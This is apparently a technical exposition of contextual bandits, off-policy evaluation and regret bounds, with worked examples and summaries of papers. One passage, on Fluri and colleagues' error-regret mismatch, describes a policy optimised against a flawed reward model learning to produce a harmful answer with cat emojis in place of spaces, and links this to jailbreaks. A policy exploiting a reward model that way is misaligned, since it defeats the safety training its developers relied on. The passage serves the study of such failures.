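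An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Suppose a model predicts click or no click and is wrong 5% of the time on each of ten actions, so its all-action loss is 0.5. The standard error is 0.007 with 100,000 uniform events and 0.030 with 100,000 events from the epsilon-greedy log. If the operators marked the 5,000 or so decisions on which the system explored, an analyst can use those alone, with a factor of 10 instead of 200, and get a standard error of 0.031. The other 95,000 events add almost no precision because nearly all of them concern the default action.

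An analyst can also fit the model with these weights. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on uniform data, but it is noisier.

### From prediction error to regret

Operators usually want a reward model to help them choose actions, and the simplest policy is to take the action with the highest prediction. *The Offset Tree for Learning with Partial Labels* (Beygelzimer and Langford, 2008) bounds the regret of this policy. Let Δ(a, x) again be the prediction minus the true expected reward μ(a, x), and let e be the average of Δ² when actions are chosen uniformly. The policy's regret relative to the best action in every context is at most √(2Ke).

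The following argument is equivalent to their proof. In a given context, let a* be the best action and â the top-rated one.

1. The model rates â at least as high as a*. So if μ(a*) exceeds μ(â) by some amount, the model must have under-rated a* and over-rated â by at least that amount in total. The regret is therefore at most |Δ(a*)| + |Δ(â)|.
2. For any two numbers, (u + v)² ≤ 2(u² + v²). The squared regret is therefore at most 2[Δ(a*)² + Δ(â)²].
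3. Adding the squared errors of the other actions can only increase this, so the squared regret is at most 2 Σₐ Δ(a, x)². By the identity, the sum is K times the average squared error in that context.
4. Take square roots and average over contexts. An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, which gives √(2Ke).

With K = 10 and e = 0.001, the bound is √0.02, or about 0.14 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Regret can be that high. Suppose the best action is worth 0.64 and another is worth 0.50, but the model predicts 0.57 for both and the tie goes to the 0.50 action. If the other eight actions are all worse and the model predicts their rewards exactly, the mean squared error is 2 × 0.07² / 10, or just under 0.001, and the regret is 0.14.

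The worst case occurs only when every context has this error. If the same total error is spread evenly over a tenth of the contexts, e is 0.01 there and 0 elsewhere, so the regret is at most 0.45 in those contexts and 0.045 overall.

Because of the square root, squared error must fall a hundredfold to lower the regret bound tenfold. Beygelzimer and Langford call the square root undesirable, since the bound is uninformative once it exceeds 1. With ten actions, this happens when e is above 0.05.

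*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) proves the corresponding bound for epsilon-greedy, which is √(2K/ε) times the root mean squared error on the actions taken. This equals √(2e/p), where p = ε/K and e is now the mean squared error on the actions epsilon-greedy chose. With ε = 5%, ten actions and e = 0.001, the bound is 0.63.

That figure is a little pessimistic for their algorithm. The top-rated action is also the default, so only the best action can have the low probability of 0.005. An earlier line of their proof, which has 1/p(a*) + 1/p(â) instead of 2/p, gives 0.45.

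### Separating prediction error from noise

The bound uses the error against the expected reward, but a log contains actual rewards. For a given context and action, the average squared difference between prediction and reward is

E[(μ̂ − r)²] = Δ² + σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the reward. When 5% of readers click, σ² is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. A good model with e = 0.001 will have a measured squared error of 0.0485, and a perfect model will have 0.0475. If an analyst with ten actions put 0.0485 into the formula, the bound would come to 0.98 instead of 0.14.

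Beygelzimer and Langford avoid this by defining the regressor's error as its squared error minus the lowest squared error any function could achieve. Both terms include the same noise, so it cancels. But the lowest achievable error is unknown in practice, so the difference is hard to measure.

Comparing two models on the same events is easier, because noise adds the same expected amount to both measured errors. The difference between those errors is therefore an unbiased estimate of the difference in e. It shows which model is better but doesn't measure how large e is for either one.

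Repeated outcomes can be used to estimate e itself. If two people independently rate the same response to the same prompt, with ratings r₁ and r₂, the product (μ̂ − r₁)(μ̂ − r₂) has expectation Δ², because the ratings' deviations from their mean are independent and average to zero. A news site can't do this because each visit happens only once.

Theoretical work usually bounds e using a guarantee about the fitting method instead. If one of M candidate functions is the true expected reward, least squares on n uniform events has e of order ln(M/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. Substituting this into √(2Ke) gives regret of order √(K·ln(M/δ)/n), the same order as searching M policies with IPS. Unlike the IPS search, this argument requires one of the candidates to be correct.

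### What goes wrong without exploration

Suppose there are two actions with true rewards of 0.5 and 0.9, and the model predicts 0.5 and 0.1. A system that always takes the action with the highest predicted reward will always take the first. The prediction for that action is exact, so the chosen-action error is zero however long the log becomes, but the regret is 0.4 on every decision.

The all-action loss is (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64. If the system explored uniformly on 5% of decisions, it would take the second action with probability p = 0.025. The measured error would then be 0.025 × 0.64 = 0.016, and multiplying by 1/p = 40 gives the full 0.64. Without exploration, p is zero, so no finite factor can recover the all-action loss from the measured error.

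If the model had overestimated the second action's reward, the system would have taken that action, recorded lower rewards than predicted and corrected the model at the next update. Underestimates can last indefinitely because they prevent the system from collecting the data that would correct them. Overestimates are also dangerous when a system fits a reward model once and then optimises a policy against it, because no new rewards arrive to correct them.

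### When the bound is loose, and when uniform data hurt

The loss under a deterministic policy is K times the measured loss only if all the model's error falls on the actions that policy takes. If the error is the same on every action, the factor is 1. For a policy that takes the top-rated action, the factor lies in between, because the policy tends to select actions that the model overrates. For example, if ten actions are equally good and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the top-rated action has an average squared error about 2.7 times the overall mean. The regret is still zero in this case, because large errors on the selected actions do harm only if they lead the policy to choose a worse action.

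Uniform data weight errors on good and bad actions equally. If the model is flexible enough to fit the rewards of all actions, the only drawback is that equal weighting requires more data. A misspecified model, one that cannot match the true rewards with any parameters, has to trade accuracy on some actions for accuracy on others.

Consider a site with ten articles, where half of the readers are sports fans:

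| | Other readers | Sports fans |
|---|---|---|
| A, a good sports article | 50% | 70% |
| B, not about sport | 60% | 60% |
| Eight weak sports articles, each | 20% | 10% |

The best policy shows A to fans and B to everyone else. Suppose the model gives each article its own average click rate, but assumes that being a fan changes the rate by the same amount for every sports article. On uniform data, least squares sets this amount to the average over the nine sports articles, (20 − 8 × 10)/9 = −6.7 percentage points. The model then predicts that 63% of other readers and 57% of fans will click A, against 60% for B. Choosing the article with the higher prediction therefore shows B to fans and A to everyone else, which is wrong for both groups and gives a regret of 0.1. The mean squared error is only 0.002, and the theorem allows a regret of up to 0.2 for an error of that size.

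If the log had instead shown A and B 45% of the time each, and each weak article 1.25% of the time, ordinary least squares would have estimated the difference at +14.5 points. The predictions for A would be 53% and 67%, and both choices would be right. But the all-action loss would be 0.12 instead of 0.02, because of errors on articles that should not be shown. Weighting this log by inverse propensity would reproduce the uniform fit and its two wrong choices.

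The site would need some prior knowledge to choose those probabilities. Foster and Rakhlin describe a rule, inverse gap weighting, that derives them from the current model. It gives each action the probability

1 / (λ + 2γ · gap),

where the gap is the difference between the highest prediction and the prediction for that action, γ controls how much the system explores, and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. An action with a low rating seldom gets tried. But for such an action to be the best, the model must have made a large error, and even a few trials of it add a lot to the measured loss.

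These two effects balance. Foster and Rakhlin prove that, whatever the true rewards are, the randomised choice has regret of at most K/γ plus γ times the mean squared error on the actions it takes. In the example with predictions of 0.5 and 0.1, the rule with γ = 10 tries the second action on 11% of decisions.

### Reducing the problem to classification

Beygelzimer and Langford's offset tree avoids predicting rewards. It learns which of two actions is better, using any ordinary algorithm for two-class classification.

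With two actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the method turns each logged event into one training example. The label is the action taken if the reward r is at least 1/2, and the other action otherwise. The example's weight is |r − 1/2| divided by the propensity of the action taken. If that propensity is 0.5, a reward of 0.9 gives the action taken a weight of 0.8, and a reward of 0.1 gives the other action the same weight.

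Averaged over the log, the weight in favour of action 1 minus the weight in favour of action 2 equals μ(1, x) − μ(2, x). A classifier that picks the wrong action therefore has an excess weighted error equal to the regret of that choice. The method then resamples the examples in proportion to their weights, which gives an ordinary classification problem. The average total weight is |r₁ − 1/2| + |r₂ − 1/2|, which is at most 1, so the policy's regret is no larger than the classifier's excess error rate. Without the offset of 1/2, the total could reach 2 and the bound on regret would double.

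The best offset is the median reward. When only 5% of readers click, the median is 0, and an offset of 0 reduces the average total weight from 1 to 0.1.

With K actions, the method arranges them as in a knockout tournament. A classifier at each of the K − 1 matches learns which of the two remaining actions is better, using only events whose action won its earlier matches. The regret of the overall winner is at most the sum of the regrets at the matches, which gives

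policy regret ≤ (K − 1) × excess error rate of the classifier.

The excess error rate is calculated over the pooled examples from all the matches. With ten actions and an excess error rate of 0.01, the regret is at most 0.09. This bound is proportional to the excess error rate, whereas √(2Ke) grows with the square root of e. The two bounds aren't directly comparable, because an excess error rate and a squared prediction error measure different things. Beygelzimer and Langford also analyse an older method that weights each action by its reward over its propensity and then compares all pairs. Its bound has a factor of K(K − 1) instead of K − 1, which for ten actions is 90 instead of 9.

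They also prove that no conversion to two-class classification can have a smaller factor than K − 1. Suppose there are K equally likely contexts, and in each one a different action has reward 1 while the others have reward 0. In a uniform log, all but 1/K of the events have a reward of 0. An adversarial classifier can answer as if the reward were always 0 and be wrong on at most 1/K of the events. Its answers then contain no information about which action is right, so the resulting policy loses (K − 1)/K on average, which is at least K − 1 times the classifier's error. With full information, every event would have shown the rewarded action.

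### One random action in a longer sequence

The previous section showed that importance weights grow as K^H over a sequence of H decisions. Beygelzimer and Langford report the same growth for a straightforward extension of their bounds and conclude that further progress needs additional assumptions.

Mhammedi, Block and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Model-Free Exploration in Low-Rank MDPs*, make such assumptions. In a low-rank Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next context depend on the current context and action through a small number of features, which the learner does not know in advance. Their algorithm, VoX, uses a subroutine that works backwards from the last decision:

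1. To learn about step t, it reaches that step with a policy drawn from a collection that covers the contexts reachable there.
2. It takes one action uniformly at random.
3. It follows the policy it has already learned for the later steps and records the total reward from step t onwards.
4. It fits a function to these totals by least squares, and from then on takes the top-rated action at step t.

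Least squares guarantees that the squared error, averaged over the random action, is at most a small number e. The proof needs a bound for whichever action the policy takes. The largest of K squared errors cannot exceed their sum, so the squared error on the worst action is at most Ke on average. Choosing the top-rated action at each step loses at most twice the largest error, so the loss on the training contexts is at most 2√(Ke). For K = 10 and e = 0.001 this is 0.2, weaker than the 0.14 obtained by counting the two errors separately.

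The optimal policy may visit contexts in different proportions from those in the training data. The covering policies limit the effect to a factor of 1/α inside the square root, where α measures how well they cover the contexts. The losses at each step then add up.

The bound for this subroutine grows with H·√(K/α) and has no factor of K^H, because the learner draws only one random action at a time and uses a fitted function to estimate the value of later steps. The bound requires that the function class contain the true values and that covering policies already exist for each step. VoX has to build those policies as it runs, and the total number of sequences it needs grows with K² and with much higher powers of the number of features.

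### Accurate reward models with bad optimal policies

When K is very large, the average loss on a uniform log can be small even if the model is badly wrong about one action. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 possible responses to a prompt. One response has a true reward of 0, the best has a reward of 1, and the model predicts slightly more than 1 for the bad one. If all the other predictions are exact, the mean squared error under uniform choice is about 0.001. With ten actions, an error of 0.001 would guarantee a regret of at most 0.14, but here the policy that picks the top-rated response has a regret of 1.

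Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this error-regret mismatch. They treat a data distribution as safe if every reward model whose average error on it is below a chosen limit leads to an optimal policy whose regret is below another chosen limit. Any distribution that gives positive probability to every state and action is safe if the error limit is strict enough.

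How strict the limit on the chosen action's loss has to be depends on p, the smallest probability in the distribution. The regret bound √(2e/p) stays below 0.1 only if the squared error e is below 0.0005 when p is 0.1, and below 5 × 10⁻⁹ when p is one in a million.

If the limits are fixed in advance, a distribution is unsafe whenever some bad policy takes actions that rarely appear in the data. When many bad policies share no actions, no distribution can give substantial probability to the actions of all of them, so every distribution is unsafe, including the uniform one. One example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The training data may contain many harmful answers with low rewards, but few or none in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A model could assign such an answer a high reward with almost no effect on its average error, and a policy optimised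 against the model could then learn to produce it.

They extend the result to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a preference model to comparisons between responses and then train a language model against it. RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving far from a reference model, usually the language model before this training. Even with this penalty, if every prompt has some bad response that the reference model is sufficiently unlikely to produce, some preference model fits the comparison data well and still leads to a policy with high regret.

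These are worst-case results. A single harmful reward model makes a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it. Real reward models share parameters across responses, so what they learn from ordinary harmful answers may carry over to the emoji version. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than the worst case. They also derive exact conditions for safety when there is no penalty, but checking these conditions requires the true reward function, so they are useful mainly in theory and in small examples.

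Fluri and colleagues call their results "weak evidence" that current alignment techniques are not mature enough for high-stakes use. They offer error-regret mismatch as one possible explanation for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), but they leave open how many of the failures seen in practice it explains.

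## What uniform exploration costs a learning system

Exploring gives up some reward, but a system that never explores can get stuck on a worse action. In an example from Foster and Rakhlin, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 three quarters of the time and 0 otherwise. A greedy system tries each once and then always takes the one with the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, the better action gives 0 on its only trial and the system loses an average of 0.25 on every later round, so the expected loss over a million rounds is about 62,500.

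A system's cumulative regret is the total reward it loses while learning, compared with following the best policy from the start. How fast this regret grows with the number of rounds, T, depends on how the system explores.

### Exploring first

The simplest scheme, explore-first, chooses actions uniformly at random for n rounds. It then picks the policy with the highest IPS estimate from a class of M policies and follows it for the remaining rounds. With rewards between 0 and 1, we can bound the scheme's cumulative regret as follows, leaving out constant factors.

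1. Each exploration round loses at most 1, so exploration costs at most n.
2. After n uniform events, the chosen policy's regret per round is of order √(K ln M / n), by the result on searching a class of policies. The remaining rounds therefore cost at most T·√(K ln M / n).
3. The total is at most n + T·√(K ln M / n). The first term grows with n and the second shrinks.
4. Setting the derivative to zero gives n = (T/2)^(2/3) · (K ln M)^(1/3). At this point the second term is exactly twice the first, so the total is 3n.

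The regret is therefore of order T^(2/3) · (K ln M)^(1/3). If T is 1,000,000, K is 10 and ln M is 10 (about 22,000 policies), the best n is about 29,000 and the regret is about 88,000. About 29,000 of that regret comes from exploration and about 58,000 from following a policy that isn't quite the best.

Step 1 overstates the regret from exploration because random choices rarely lose everything. In the two-article example, showing B to everyone earned 50% and flipping a coin earned 45%, so each exploration round added only 0.05 to the regret on average. Using 0.05 instead of 1 in the formula raises the best number of exploration rounds, n, to about 215,000 and lowers the total regret to about 32,000.

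Explore-first also requires the operators to know T in advance. If they plan for a million rounds and the service runs for 100 million, the system keeps following a policy chosen from 29,000 events. The bound is then 5.9 million, compared with 1.9 million if they had chosen n for the longer period.

### Exploring throughout

Epsilon-greedy spreads exploration over the whole period. By round t, it has collected about εt uniform events, so the policy it follows has regret per round of order √(K ln M / (εt)). Over all rounds this adds up to 2√(T·K ln M / ε), and exploration adds at most εT. The total is smallest at ε = (K ln M / T)^(1/3), which again gives regret of order T^(2/3). In the example, ε is 4.6% and the regret is about 139,000. This is higher than for explore-first because the early greedy choices are based on very few events.

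The best ε falls as T grows. A system that keeps ε fixed loses a constant amount per round to exploration, no matter how much it has learned.

Langford and Zhang (2007), in *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*, remove the need to know T. Their epoch-greedy algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Take one action uniformly at random and add the event to an exploration log.
2. Find the policy with the highest estimated value on that log.
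3. Follow this policy for about 1/εₙ rounds, where n is the number of events in the exploration log and εₙ is a bound on the policy's regret per round, here √(K ln M / n).

The random choice in each epoch adds at most 1 to the regret. The algorithm then follows its current best policy for about 1/εₙ rounds, each adding about εₙ, which also totals about 1. Its regret is therefore divided evenly between exploring and following the current best policy. In the example, it follows a policy for 10 rounds after its 10,000th random choice and for 20 rounds after its 40,000th. It completes about 58,000 epochs in a million rounds, so its regret is at most about 117,000. Langford and Zhang prove that not knowing T multiplies the regret bound by at most three.

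Epoch-greedy learns only from the exploration log, because the other rounds involve no random choice.

This table compares the bounds, all without constant factors, with the rate that better algorithms achieve.

| Method | Regret, T = 1 million | Regret, T = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Explore-first, T known | 88,000 | 1.9 million |
| Epsilon-greedy, best fixed ε | 139,000 | 3.0 million |
| Epoch-greedy, T unknown | 117,000 | 2.6 million |
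| √(KT ln M) | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Langford and Zhang also show that epoch-greedy can do much better if one policy is clearly the best. If that policy beats every other in the class by at least Δ, a version that adapts to the observed lead has regret of order K(ln M + ln T)/Δ², or about 24,000 for Δ = 0.1 in the example. But a class of 22,000 policies is likely to contain some that are nearly as good as the best one. With Δ = 0.01, the expression is 2.4 million, more than the number of rounds.

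### Reaching the square-root rate

Uniform exploration keeps testing actions that the data have already shown to be bad. To reach the √(KT ln M) rate, a system has to explore those actions less. The older Exp4 algorithm reaches this rate without assuming that contexts and rewards come from a fixed distribution, but according to Langford and Zhang, its computation grows in proportion to the number of policies. *Taming the Monster* (2014) reaches the same rate with repeated calls to a classification algorithm, and requires accurate estimates only for good policies.

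Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, use a reward model instead. Their algorithm, SquareCB, uses the inverse gap weighting rule from the previous section, which Abe and Long proposed in 1999. In this version, every action except the top-rated one gets the probability

1 / (K + γ · gap),

and the top-rated action gets the rest. After each round, the system updates the model with the observed reward.

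If the model is accurate, the system loses g in reward each time it takes an action with a gap of g. The expected loss from that action is g/(K + γg) per round, which is always less than 1/γ. When γg is much larger than K, a gap ten times as large adds little to this loss, because the system takes the action about a tenth as often. The expected loss from all exploration is less than K/γ per round.

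The model's errors cause the rest of the regret. Summed over all rounds, and with the constants in *Beyond UCB*, the earlier bound for this rule limits the total regret to

2KT/γ + (γ/4) · (sum of squared prediction errors on the actions taken).

If one of M candidate models is correct, a suitable fitting method keeps this sum on the order of ln M, regardless of the number of rounds. Choosing γ of order √(KT / ln M) balances the two terms and gives regret of order √(KT ln M). The main difference from explore-first is that the system can lose much less reward per round to exploration without weakening the regret bound.

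The gap between the two rates is large over long periods, but constants matter over short ones. In the example, the figure of 10,000 for SquareCB leaves out constants, and the full theorem guarantees regret below about 105,000 with 95% confidence. The figure of 88,000 for explore-first also leaves out constants.

No algorithm can do much better in general. Even without contexts, every algorithm has regret of order √(KT) on some problem. With contexts, regret can stay this high for general model classes even when the best action is far ahead of the others everywhere. Foster and Rakhlin construct problems with two actions, no noise and a lead of more than 0.25 in every context, where any algorithm still has expected regret of at least √T/16. This is consistent with epoch-greedy's result for a clear lead, because the policies in these problems differ in value by only about 1/√T.

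SquareCB depends on the reward model more than explore-first does. Explore-first with IPS competes with the best policy in its class whether or not any reward model is correct. If the best model in SquareCB's class can be wrong by up to b, the regret has an extra term of order b·√K·T. With b = 0.01 and ten actions, this is about 32,000 over a million rounds, three times the main term. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) states the same dependence on √K·T. This term grows linearly in T, so it eventually exceeds any T^(2/3) bound.

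*Bypassing the Monster* (2020) proves that, when the model class contains the true rewards, a system can achieve the optimal rate using the best-fitting model's predictions without adjusting them for uncertainty. Inverse gap weighting provides all the exploration it needs.

### What kind of log is left behind

Inverse gap weighting gives every action a positive probability that the system can compute and record, so the log gives unbiased IPS estimates for any policy.

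In the running example, γ is about 1,000. An action that the model rates 0.01 below the best has a propensity of 1/20, one rated 0.1 below has 1/110, and one rated a full point below has 1/1,010. Uniform choice would give each of them 1/10. To evaluate a policy that always takes actions rated 0.1 below the best, we need roughly 11 times as many events as with a uniform log.

At an exploration rate of 4.6%, epsilon-greedy gives every non-default action a propensity of 0.0046. Inverse gap weighting gives a higher propensity to actions with a predicted gap of less than about 0.2 and a lower one to the rest. Its log is therefore better for evaluating policies that resemble the current one or choose actions the model rates almost as highly, and worse for evaluating policies that take actions the model rates poorly. If the model is wrong about those poorly rated actions, the log will contain little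 evidence of the error.

Some algorithms with the square-root rate leave no usable propensities. The upper confidence bound (UCB) method computes a confidence interval for each action's reward and takes the action with the highest upper limit. It explores because actions with few trials have wide intervals. But the past data fully determine its choice, so the log lacks coverage for any policy that would have chosen differently.

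### Reward during learning and the final policy

Cumulative regret counts every loss during learning, but sometimes only the quality of the final choice matters. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, compare two kinds of trial. When doctors test treatments for a severe disease, the patients in the trial need good treatment too. When a company tests several formulas for a skin cream, a poor formula does little harm during the test, and the company cares about the quality of the one it ends up selling. The relevant measure for the cream is simple regret, the expected reward lost per decision by using the final choice instead of the best one.

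Low cumulative regret gives a guarantee on simple regret. If we pick a past round at random and deploy the policy used in that round, its expected regret is the average regret per round. SquareCB's regret of order 10,000 over a million rounds therefore gives a final policy with simple regret of order 0.01. Exploring uniformly for all million rounds gives simple regret of the same order, √(K ln M / T) = 0.01. So in the worst case, uniform exploration can lose far more reward during learning without finding a better policy.

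The situation is different when the best action has a clear lead. Bubeck and colleagues study the problem of finding the best of K actions without contexts. Uniform allocation of n trials gives each action n/K, and the chance that a given worse action has a higher average than the best one is at most e^(−nΔ²/K), where Δ is the best action's lead over it. With ten actions, a lead of 0.1 and 10,000 trials, the chance is at most one in 22,000, and it falls exponentially with more trials.

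An algorithm with low cumulative regret can't match this in the long run. Bubeck and colleagues prove that, if an algorithm guarantees cumulative regret of order R(n) on every problem with rewards of 0 or 1, its simple regret is at least

(Δ/2) · e^(−D·R(n))

on some problems, where D is a constant and Δ is now the smallest lead. More precisely, for any three or more different success rates below 1, there is some way of assigning them to the actions for which the bound holds. Good algorithms such as UCB have R(n) of order ln n, so their simple regret falls no faster than a power of n.

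The proof uses the possibility of an unlucky start. It compares the original problem with a second one, in which the best action is replaced by one that always pays 0. In the second problem, an algorithm with low cumulative regret takes that action only about ln n times. In the original problem, the best action might also pay 0 on that many trials, and the algorithm would then see the same data and behave the same way. The probability of this falls only as a power of n because the number of trials is so small. The full proof also makes the worst action pay 0, so that the data cannot be used to tell the best action from the worst. With uniform allocation, the best action would have to pay 0 on n/K trials, which is exponentially unlikely.

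This advantage may take a long time to appear. If the best action leads by only 0.01, the bound for uniform allocation after 10,000 trials is e^(−0.1), or 90%, which is almost no guarantee. Bubeck and colleagues find in theory and simulations that, at small or moderate n, algorithms designed for low cumulative regret can choose better final actions than uniform allocation. These algorithms use fewer trials on obviously bad actions, which leaves more for the close competitors.

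### The trade-off with contexts

Krishnamurthy, Athey and colleagues (2023), in *Proportional Response*, prove a related trade-off for contextual bandits. Their algorithm has a setting ω between 1 and K that controls how much weight it gives to the final policy. In each context, it uses a fitted reward model to build a set of actions that might be the best. It often chooses uniformly within this set so that it takes the unknown best policy's actions more often, which reduces the variance of that policy's estimated value. With ten actions, choosing uniformly among all of them takes the best one only a tenth of the time.

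The algorithm's simple regret is never of a worse order than the best possible worst-case rate. If the best action beats the others by a fixed amount in every context and the model class is correct, simple regret eventually falls below that rate by a factor of √ω. But on the same problems, cumulative regret rises above the worst-case rate for cumulative regret by the same factor.

For ten actions and ω = 10, each factor is about 3.2. In the running example, simple regret would fall from about 0.01 to 0.003, while cumulative regret would rise from about 10,000 to 32,000. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid this tradeoff. On problems where the best action leads by 0.24 in every context, any algorithm that guarantees the √ω improvement in simple regret must have cumulative regret of at least order √ω times the worst-case rate.

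The extra regret is worth accepting if the final policy runs long enough. An improvement of 0.007 per decision makes up for the additional 22,000 in regret after about three million decisions. A service that replaces its policy every week may never reach that point unless it has a lot of traffic.

### Exploring where predictions are uncertain

When actions share features, choosing the action with the most uncertain reward is a more natural way to find a good final policy than choosing uniformly. Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Simple Regret Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Bandits*, assume that expected reward is a weighted sum of d known features, or a logistic function of such a sum. When the reward is a weighted sum, their algorithm always takes the action whose predicted reward is most uncertain. This uncertainty depends on which features are already in the log,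 not on the rewards, so the algorithm does not use the rewards until the end, when it fits the weights and returns the policy that takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

The simple regret of this policy is of order d/√T, up to a logarithmic factor. Liu and colleagues prove the same rate for the logistic case, which had no earlier bound on simple regret. In that case the algorithm also has to estimate the weights during exploration, because the noise in a click depends on the click's probability. A randomised version that needs less computation has a bound of order d^(3/2)/√T in both cases. With ten features and a million rounds, the two rates are about 0.01 and 0.03.

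Neither rate contains the number of actions. Suppose only one of 1,000 actions has a particular feature. Uniform choice would test that feature about once in every 1,000 rounds, whereas the uncertainty rule would choose that action early because the log contains nothing like it. However, the guarantee depends on the assumed form of the rewards. Like UCB, the non-randomised version produces a log that can be used to fit the assumed model but not to compute an IPS estimate that would hold if the model were wrong.

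### Errors that cannot be undone

All these bounds assume that a bad action does limited harm and that the system can continue afterwards. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees rely on trying essentially every behaviour, which is unacceptable if some mistakes are irreparable.

They therefore change the objective to maximising the product of the payoffs from all rounds. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product is the system's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe.

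A system can have a nearly perfect average reward and still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe over many rounds. Suppose one of ten actions has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the others are safe. A uniformly random choice is then safe with probability 0.999, but the probability of getting through all 29,000 exploration rounds of the explore-first example safely is only about 1 in 4 trillion. To have a 99% chance of getting through a million rounds, a system must keep its average risk per round to about one in 100 million.

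In Plaut and colleagues' setting, the system can ask a mentor for help only a limited number of times, and it can transfer what it learns between similar inputs. They first prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks the mentor in a constant share of rounds or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, the system may not be able to tell from past answers what to do next, and guessing is too dangerous.

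Their positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a class that is learnable in the standard online model, where an algorithm gets feedback after every round and can bring its average regret down to zero. For such classes, they give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking the mentor both approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The system asks the mentor instead of trying dangerous actions, but someone has to supply a mentor who knows what is safe and is available before the system acts.

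In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) consider a system without a mentor. In each round, it can either commit, carrying out an existing policy for the task, or abstain, which always gives a reward of 0. The reward for committing has an upper limit but can be arbitrarily negative. Inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, and similar inputs have similar expected rewards, which differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the inputs.

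This last assumption lets the system learn about nearby inputs from one bad outcome. If L is 10 and the expected reward at some input is −5, the expected reward must be negative at every input less than 0.5 away. The algorithm chooses a trusted region of inputs and commits only inside it, and only where the evidence has not already shown that committing is harmful. Liaw and Plaut prove that its cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round approaches zero.

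This safety guarantee is weaker than the one in the model with a mentor. The algorithm still learns which inputs are harmful by acting on some of them instead of abstaining, and the guarantee covers total reward, so it allows some losses. It also requires abstaining to be safe. That may be true for a system that recommends articles, but a doctor who withholds treatment can do as much damage as one who chooses the wrong treatment.

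Excluding dangerous actions from exploration also means the log doesn't cover policies that take them. With the abstain option, the error would be hard to notice. If a new policy commits on inputs where the logged system always abstained, IPS gives those decisions a reward of zero, the same as abstaining. The estimate would therefore omit the losses that abstaining was meant to prevent.

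## Experiments on labelled datasets with most outcomes hidden

A real log contains only the rewards of the actions the system chose, so researchers can't check an offline estimate against the truth without deploying the policy. They can check one using a classification dataset, because it gives the reward of every action. Each example has features, such as the pixels of a handwritten digit, and one correct label out of K. Researchers treat the features as the context and the labels as the actions, with a reward of 1 for the correct label and 0 for any other. For each example, a program draws one label at random, records whether it was correct and hides the rewards of the other labels. If the image shows a 7 and the program draws a 3, the log records only that 3 was wrong.

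A classifier is then a policy, and its value is its accuracy. Researchers can compute the accuracy from the full labels, compare it with the estimate from the log, and repeat the random draws hundreds of times to measure bias and variance separately. They also control how the log is generated. *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* (2019), for example, keeps the evaluated policy fixed and varies the logging policy. Dudík and colleagues also point out that public classification datasets are more common than public logs of decisions.

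### Testing the doubly robust estimator

In 2011, Dudík and colleagues took this design from Beygelzimer and Langford and applied it to nine datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection. The datasets had 214 to 20,000 examples and 4 to 26 labels. For each one, they did the following:

1. They split the dataset in half and trained a classifier on the first half with every label visible.
2. They measured its error rate on the second half, again with every label visible. This was the true answer.
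3. They hid the labels in the second half by uniform draws and estimated the error rate with IPS, the direct method and the doubly robust (DR) estimator. The last two used a linear model fitted to the first half.
4. They repeated the third step 500 times.

The table gives the root mean squared error for six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Examples | Labels | IPS | DR | Direct method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
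| glass | 214 | 6 | 0.194 | 0.142 | 0.147 |
| ecoli | 336 | 8 | 0.137 | 0.101 | 0.129 |
| yeast | 1,484 | 10 | 0.099 | 0.076 | 0.193 |
| optdigits | 5,620 | 10 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.175 |
| pendigits | 10,992 | 10 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.208 |
| letter | 20,000 | 26 | 0.049 | 0.030 | 0.213 |

On the other three datasets, DR was slightly better than IPS. Neither had a bias above 0.007 on any dataset. The direct method's error was all bias, because its linear model fit poorly and redrawing the labels in the second half could not change it. It still beat IPS on the two smallest datasets, where IPS was very noisy.

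DR gave no improvement on optdigits and pendigits, probably because IPS already had little variance there. The experiment estimated error rates, and an accurate classifier has a loss of 0 on most matching events. IPS estimates of accuracy would have been much noisier, because rewards would usually have been high.

The propensities were exactly 1/K, so IPS and DR were both unbiased. The experiment therefore tested whether DR has lower variance, but not whether it protects against wrong propensities.

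In the same paper, Dudík and colleagues also tested DR and IPS on real visit counts from about 3.9 million users of an internet portal, who averaged 23.8 visits each. They hid most of the counts using a sampling rule that depended on the users' features, then estimated the average from the rest. On average, DR's root mean squared error was 13.6% lower than IPS's.

### Learning a classifier from the hidden labels

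The differences were larger when they used the logs to train classifiers. They hid the labels in the training data, filled in the missing losses with IPS or DR estimates, and measured the error on fully labelled test data. With one learning method, switching from IPS to DR cut the error from 64% to 9% on optdigits, from 93% to 61% on letter, and from 8.9% to 8.3% on page-blocks. With a second, tree-based method, DR again beat IPS on every dataset and beat the offset tree on six of the nine.

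Some of this gap comes from coding a correct label as a loss of 0 and a wrong one as a loss of 1. When the program draws a wrong label, IPS gives that label a loss of K and all the others 0. When it draws the correct label, IPS gives every label 0, so the learner gains no information from the most useful events in the log.

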